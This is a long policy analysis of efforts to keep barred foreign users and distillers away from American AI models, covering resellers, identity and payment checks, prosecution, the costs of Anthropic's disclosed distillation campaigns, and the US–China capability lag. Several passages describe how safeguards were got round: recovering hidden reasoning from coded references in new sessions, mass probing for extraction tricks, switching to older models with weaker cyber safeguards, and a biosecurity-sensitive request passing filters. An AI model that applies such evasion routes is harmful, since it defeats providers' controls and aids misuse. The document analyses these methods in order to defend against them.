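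In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory about Chinese companies copying American AI models. The agencies advised AI companies to check prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour together for suspicious signs. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, they also suggested subtly changing the answers given to users suspected of malicious copying.

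This second measure has an advantage over a ban, because a reseller who gets slightly worse answers may not realise that he needs another account. But in the invented example, about 50,000 honest users flagged by mistake would also get worse answers, and they could not appeal because they would not know it was happening. A provider could defend the measure only if it first greatly reduced its false alarms.

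AI companies can also make it harder for bots to sign up. Okta advises them to require a passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, from every new user. It says it has not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, but that could be because few services require them. Okta concedes that a passkey won't stop a determined human from creating an account, so the requirement might not have stopped the recruits in Indonesia.

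### Sharing signals between companies

A campaign that spreads its requests over several providers may look small to each. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the NSA, FBI and CISA described requests routed across different accounts and platforms. The agencies named six Chinese companies and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. No single developer could have learned all this from its own logs. But the agencies dated the campaigns to at least the end of 2024, so their warning came late.

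Okta's attempt to disrupt one reseller gives limited evidence of what happens after someone shares a warning. The reseller pooled accounts that carried free cloud credit. According to a page its operators left exposed, it had 881 users, 872 of them active. Those are the operators' own figures, and nothing shows how many of the users were in barred countries.

Before publishing, Okta alerted Anthropic and Cloudflare, whose web delivery service had been hiding the location of the reseller's server. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one of the reseller's sites, but by 16 July it had declined to act on another. Okta also told Amazon and Google that similar services were abusing the credit the two companies offer new customers, but it did not report any result.

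Users can also switch to another company when one closes their accounts. Liu recently added three Gemini accounts after Google's new model traced a fault that Claude had missed. He told Cheng that he might spend his money on Gemini if he lost another Claude account. Google would need to know about Anthropic's bans to recognise him.

But a shared blacklist would make each mistake more serious. A researcher wrongly flagged by Anthropic can now go to OpenAI. If the companies pooled their flags automatically, she might lose access to every leading model at once, and she would have to find out which company had made the error. Companies could avoid some of this by sharing card numbers, network details and descriptions of the fraud, and letting each provider decide about individuals.

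### Tracing payments

Payments in the trade can leave traces at two points, when the customer pays the relay and when somebody pays the provider. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, studied payments to relays. It surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. It also found that payments from wallets it suspected of Chinese links rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models.

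Chainalysis admits that its data can't confirm why the payments rose. Its summary does not show how it identified the wallets as Chinese, so outsiders have to trust its method. The companies' own terms bar people in China from using Claude and ChatGPT, and in June Commerce withdrew its only order against foreign users of a model. Chainalysis instead says that the US government bars this use, and it describes the relays as evading American export controls.

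If 40% of services accept cryptocurrency, most do not, and those that do may still take most of their income in yuan. American investigators can read a public blockchain, but they would need Beijing's help to get records from WeChat or Alipay. Cheng found a shop that rents out verified accounts and quotes its prices in a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. Circle can freeze tokens at a particular address, so sanctions could seriously hurt a seller who accepts them, though the seller could switch to another currency.

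Payment records may be more useful than a recruit's documents or prompts, which don't identify the broker. Victoria's brokers supplied the card for her subscription, and some of the cards that Azwa's recruits received did not work. A provider can see when one card, or a run of cards from one issuer, pays for accounts in many people's names, and that would point it to the broker. No provider has published evidence of how well this works against relays.

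Payment checks would be least effective against the engineer in Ohio, because she pays for Claude with her own card and her client's payment looks like any other consulting fee.

### Prosecuting and sanctioning resellers

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) argues that resellers are breaking the law and that Washington already has the tools to act against them. Prosecution would counter the premise that an adversary can find a proxy at an acceptable price, since anyone who might go to prison will want more money or refuse.

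American prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone yet with reselling access to Claude or ChatGPT, but they have brought chip-smuggling cases. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the evidence in the indictment, which includes bank records, a purchase order for 27 servers and a packing list showing them going to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator then allegedly wrote in an email that all 27 had gone on to China.

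Lui is a middleman in much the same sense as a relay operator, but a person who forwards a chatbot's answers creates no shipping records such as a packing list. Prosecutors can also charge Lui with breaking export controls, but that charge is harder to bring against a reseller of Claude while no such control covers ordinary use of the model.

In the North Korean cases, prosecutors convicted Chapman of fraud and identity theft without having to show that she had exported anything. A reseller who uses stolen cards or another person's documents could face similar charges. An American who verifies an account honestly and then lends it out is harder to prosecute for fraud, since the provider still receives its fee. The Supreme Court made such cases easier in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that lying to bring about a deal can be wire fraud even if the victim loses no money. Prosecutors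 would still have to prove that the account holder lied to the provider about something that mattered to it.

It is hard to tell whether such prosecutions deter anyone. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, and that June American authorities searched 29 suspected laptop sites in 16 states. Either her case had deterred few others, or they had started before they heard of it. Microsoft's civil suit had a more visible effect. A court let Microsoft seize a website at the centre of the operation, and the company reported that members then began speculating about each other's identities and blaming one another.

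Sanctions can reach people who will never be tried in an American court. Just Security has proposed them for relay operators, and the Atlantic Council notes that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions. Sanctions could hurt a large relay that needs foreign banks and cloud companies, but the operator of a small one in Beijing who takes yuan and keeps no assets abroad would probably continue.

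Allowing only Americans to hold accounts would make the remaining proxies easier to punish than they are under a country block. Under a country block, the go-between may be a student in Indonesia, whom no American prosecutor will pursue for a three-dollar job. If every proxy is American, American courts can usually reach them, and most will have homes, jobs and reputations in the country. But someone must first find them, and the detection example applies to Americans as well.

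The law would also need to define the prohibited act correctly, and the Commerce Department's November rule on renting advanced chips shows how it might do so. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power "to or for" companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, including through an intermediary. To show that it did not know, the supplier is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers.

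Similar wording for AI models would cover the engineer in Ohio even if she typed every question herself, a case that the Remote Access Security Act might miss. The chip rule is enforceable because computing on that scale requires buildings, contracts and a few large customers, but the engineer's work for her client might leave no record beyond their emails.

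## Whether a partial barrier still protects anything

Every rule about who may use a model lets some foreign users through, so the case for one depends on what they can do with the access they still have. Copying Claude takes a great many of its answers, but breaking into one hospital may take only a few.

### Harm that grows with use and harm that needs a few answers

A simple formula separates the two. Let u be the number of exchanges (a request and its answer) that get past the barrier, s the number an adversary needs to do all the harm he can, and M the size of that harm. The harm is then roughly

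H = M × min(u / s, 1)

which means that harm rises in step with use until u reaches s, and then stops rising.

Suppose that copying Claude's programming ability takes 20 million exchanges, that getting one working exploit takes 20, and that 16 million exchanges get through. The copying then does 80% of its possible harm, and the exploit does all of its possible harm. If a new barrier cuts the traffic to 8 million exchanges, the harm from copying falls to 40%, but the harm from the exploit stays the same unless fewer than 20 exchanges get through.

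These numbers are invented and the formula is crude. Someone copying the model probably learns more from the first million answers than from the last million, and half an exploit is usually useless. The formula also assumes all the traffic comes from one adversary. If 200 criminals each want an exploit and a barrier turns half of them away for good, it halves the harm. But a criminal who fails can try again, and if each attempt has an even chance, 99.9% of them will get in within ten attempts. A leaky barrier mainly stops people who give up easily, and people have little reason to give up when relays sell access for less than Anthropic charges.

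In September 2026 Anthropic described two cases in which very little access was enough to cause harm or risk it. In one, a relay customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The research aimed to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's filters let the application through, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve a virus's defences against the immune system. In the other, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Halving the traffic from barred users would probably not have prevented either case.

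Some hacking needs steady access to a model. Anthropic also disrupted a group whose methods resemble those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A group that works this way needs a model week after week, so each account closure sets it back. Country blocks and identity checks therefore offer more protection against this kind of operation than against someone who wants a single piece of code.

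### The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February

Distillation is the clearest case of a harm that requires a large number of queries. The best-documented campaigns are the three that Anthropic disclosed on 23 February 2026, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked it to the accounts |
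|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its public product roadmap |

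MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, but the counts are a poor guide to what each laboratory gained, because a few exchanges like DeepSeek's may be worth more than many ordinary coding requests. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, which supplied the kind of scores developers use to train a model by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind an answer Claude had already completed.

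Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, based on network addresses, request metadata and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't repeat this work because Anthropic holds the records. Still, tracing requests to named researchers is stronger evidence than a suspicious time zone, and it doesn't depend on how good the resulting models are.

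Anthropic could not show how much the copying helped. It came closest with MiniMax, because it caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But measuring the gain would require a second version of that model trained without Claude's answers, which only MiniMax could make. Just Security expects the gain to vary with the skill a laboratory is trying to copy and how well it can use the data.

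The average account handled about 670 exchanges (16 million divided by 24,000). A programmer who sends Claude 20 requests a day would reach that number in just over a month, so the average account may not have stood out by volume. Some of these accounts also served other people. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

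### What an identity check would have added to the cost

Anthropic began its identity checks in April, two months after it disclosed these campaigns. If a recruit had been needed to verify each of the 24,000 accounts, at the roughly $3 per registration that brokers later paid in Indonesia, the checks might have cost the laboratories about $72,000, or less than half a cent per exchange. At the $10 that online sellers charged, the total would have been $240,000.

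Neither figure includes subscriptions. If every account had a $200 plan for one month, the plans would cost $4.8 million, and paying the recruits would add 1.5% to the bill. That increase would be negligible for a laboratory that can afford to train a competitive model.

A rule that admitted only Americans would make more difference. If each American proxy cost $3,000, about what some Americans accepted for helping North Korean workers, 24,000 would cost $72 million. But a laboratory would respond by using fewer accounts more heavily. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. At that rate, 2,000 American proxies could produce 16 million exchanges in under ten days and would cost about $6 million.

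Alibaba can still afford that, but an account that sends 850 requests a day is much easier to notice than one that sends 20. Expensive accounts therefore help the provider mainly by forcing a copier to concentrate its traffic in fewer accounts, where monitoring works best. Someone who needs a single exploit doesn't need to send that many requests. A laboratory could also avoid the price of a proxy by using stolen keys.

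### The White House memo and the replies

Two months after Anthropic's disclosure, the US government took up the complaint. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026), but promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and agree on good defences, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

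According to Asia Times, Kratsios also conceded in the memo that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", a point that other accounts often leave out. In terms of the formula, even a laboratory with all the access it wants gets less than the whole model.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill on the subject the day before. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would direct the government to investigate who runs these campaigns and who supplies their accounts, publish a list of them, and decide whether to put them on the Entity List. It would allow but not require the president to impose sanctions. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, so the government did name companies within a day of the memo.

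The replies from China have been brief and do not address the account records. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) did not immediately answer Reuters when Anthropic accused it in October.

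Critics have said more about Anthropic's right to complain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train Claude. An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai interprets the memo as an attempt to keep AI competition aligned with American interests. These are fair points about motive, but they don't affect whether the copying happened or whether a barrier would reduce it.

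American companies disagree too. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that on 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The signatories called distillation an essential technique and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction with narrow legal and commercial measures. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American developers had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines the offence.

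### What happened after the warning

The memo did not slow the copying. Anthropic reported to Congress a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026), the campaign ran from 22 April, the day before the memo, to 5 June.

In September Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If it counted both periods in the same way, more than 120 million of them came after 5 June. It attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot AI, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February account. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. But a warning without a penalty did not stop the laboratories, as the formula V > C + pF predicts when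 F stays near zero.

Some Chinese AI companies no longer needed their own accounts. SenseTime used transcripts bought from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. This confirms part of what developers told Qian in May, when they said that relays sold their logs and she could not verify it. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a relay that sold access only to American models, so that it could collect the conversations of the relay's customers.

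Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic thinks probably worked with the Chinese military, sent surveillance footage of a man to what he thought was Moonshot's Kimi model and asked whether the man was behaving abnormally. The request went to Claude. Supporters of exclusion have long had to infer that the Chinese military gets answers from American models. This case is more direct evidence, although the customer had not chosen an American model.

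In their September advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA called distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot AI had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Even if true, this does not establish how much worse Kimi-K3 would have been without that data. In the spring, Just Security had found that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory, and it wanted the House bill's investigation partly for that reason.

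### The defences of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic reported its first large success against distillers. It said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data they harvested by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

The methods protect Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, which distillers value more than the answers. Anthropic's API returns a coded reference instead of this text, and the customer's software sends the reference back with the next request so that Claude can continue where it left off. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had found that they could save a reference, open a new session and get Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning.

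According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic now limits how reasoning can move between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and punishes persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. The charges make it more expensive to probe for weaknesses. One laboratory had earlier sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked, so one successful trick can be enough to start copying on a large scale.

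These defences detect attempts to extract reasoning regardless of the user's nationality, so they would also stop an American who made one. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, gives a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. Because of the defences, Anthropic also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

How much protection a cut of 90% to 99% gives depends on how many exchanges a copier needs. If a full copy takes 20 million, the invented figure used earlier, a 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, enough for three-quarters of the harm. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, enough for less than 8%, so going from 90% to 99% may matter more than going from nothing to 90%. If a copier needs only 1 million, neither cut prevents anything. In its own experiments, Anthropic found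 significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had taken, which suggests that the true figure is lower than their totals.

The figures have other limits. Anthropic measured a 10- to 100-fold drop in reasoning tokens, but a laboratory can still train on ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so a distiller who switched to a method it didn't detect would appear to have stopped.

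Copiers can also switch to a less protected model. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, but gave up after Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker, and got much of what they wanted. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, which a US government testing centre rated the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking, able to build an exploit from start to finish.

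Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, which should help. But Just Security cites an April report that they shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Just Security calls on regulators to confirm that competitors may exchange details of fraudulent accounts.

### Whether barriers buy time

If barriers buy defenders time, it should show up in how far Chinese models trail American ones.

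In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the best models. Tom's Hardware considered this estimate alongside a later comparison by the research group Epoch AI and forecast a wider gap. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, instead took the scores of China's best models on dozens of tests and looked up when American models had first matched them.

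| Estimate | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security | Average since 2023 | Chinese and American frontier models | About 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Best Chinese scores and the date American models matched them | About 6.5 months |
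| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Forecast, if curbs on chips and distillation hold | Up to 9 months |

Mozilla's estimate covers open-weight models from any country, while Epoch AI's compares one Chinese model with one American one. The estimates still agree well enough to put the current lag at around half a year, and only the forecast is much higher.

80,000 Hours also reports an estimate that China's shortage of computing power should by itself have left it about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half of the gap, which would help Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips. If both estimates are right, distillation accounts for the entire difference between 13 months and six and a half. Good engineering would then have contributed nothing, yet 80,000 Hours credits DeepSeek with getting more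 out of fewer chips.

The Institute's 13-month estimate also depends on an uncertain count of chips. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, while the Federal Reserve's 2025 figures for high-end computing imply a ratio of about five. So the estimate suggests that distillation matters a lot, but it is a weak basis for predicting what would happen if distillation stopped.

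Any widening of the gap between American and Chinese models can't yet be attributed to barriers against distillation, because three things changed at about the same time. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips abroad in November, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. American companies also released better models. On Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had changed its scoring method in the preceding weeks, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

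Better American models are the easiest of the three to separate out. A new American release widens the gap in points, but it doesn't change the date on which American models first scored 47. If the lag as 80,000 Hours measures it grows over the coming months, Chinese progress has slowed.

If Chinese AI progress slowed, it would still be unclear whether chips or distillation were the cause, because the same companies are losing access to both. Zhipu copied Claude and is now reportedly short of chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips and, according to The Information, is also struggling with American models that hide their reasoning. One could look for the effect of lost distillation by checking whether Chinese models fall behind first in coding and tool use, which the distillers targeted. But Anthropic found that copied reasoning also improves skills that the copied exchanges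 barely touched, so the effects of losing it might be as widespread as those of a chip shortage.

Any effect of the October defences should appear in releases during 2027, because a model released in November was probably trained largely on data from before the defences. A laboratory that Anthropic has shut out may also be copying Gemini or GPT instead, which would hide the effect of a barrier that works.

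### When an equally capable model can be downloaded

A barrier around a hosted model stops protecting against a given misuse once people can download another model that is just as good at it. An attacker then has no need of a relay or a proxy, and no company can close his account. The protection that a barrier gives is therefore roughly

harm prevented per month × months until an equal open-weight model appears

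and a barrier that leaks badly has a smaller first term, while a barrier around a model that others will soon match has a smaller second one.

The comparison has to be made separately for each skill. In June weaker models had already reproduced the results of the Amazon jailbreak, so for that task the second term was zero on the day of the government's order. Fable's refusal to write exploits now protects only against those that GLM-5.3 cannot write. Mythos 5.2, which outperforms both at such work, may still have capabilities worth restricting.

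Based on the average lag, a Chinese model equal to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have been expected in late October. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours still expected one "within months". An average over dozens of tests may understate how long it takes to match an unusually strong hacking model, particularly one that distillers could not access. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it sold to the public. This is some evidence for limiting a model to a small vetted group, though Anthropic could have missed an attempt.

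A Chinese model might equal Mythos without being open. Alibaba's largest new model, Qwen 4, is available only as a hosted service, although most Chinese laboratories still publish the weights of their best models. If a hosted Chinese model caught up first, American barriers would no longer keep that level of ability from the Chinese state. Until an open model did too, they would still help against a criminal gang that the Chinese provider refused to serve.

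Providers also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. In one 30-day search, Anthropic found about 35 research projects associated with state institutions it regards as adversarial, most of them ordinary civilian science. It would have found none of them if the researchers had run a model themselves. This is a reason not to push harmless foreign users towards downloadable models merely to make a barrier look tighter, even while those models are still worse than the provider's.

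Distillation connects the two kinds of harm because the copied skills can end up in weights that anyone can download. A barrier that stops 90% of the traffic would not stop someone who wants one exploit. But if it slows a laboratory that needs millions of answers, it delays the day when every attacker can have the skill without anyone's permission. On that view, the strongest argument for a leaky barrier is that it delays attackers who never try to cross it. Nobody has yet measured how long the delay lasts.
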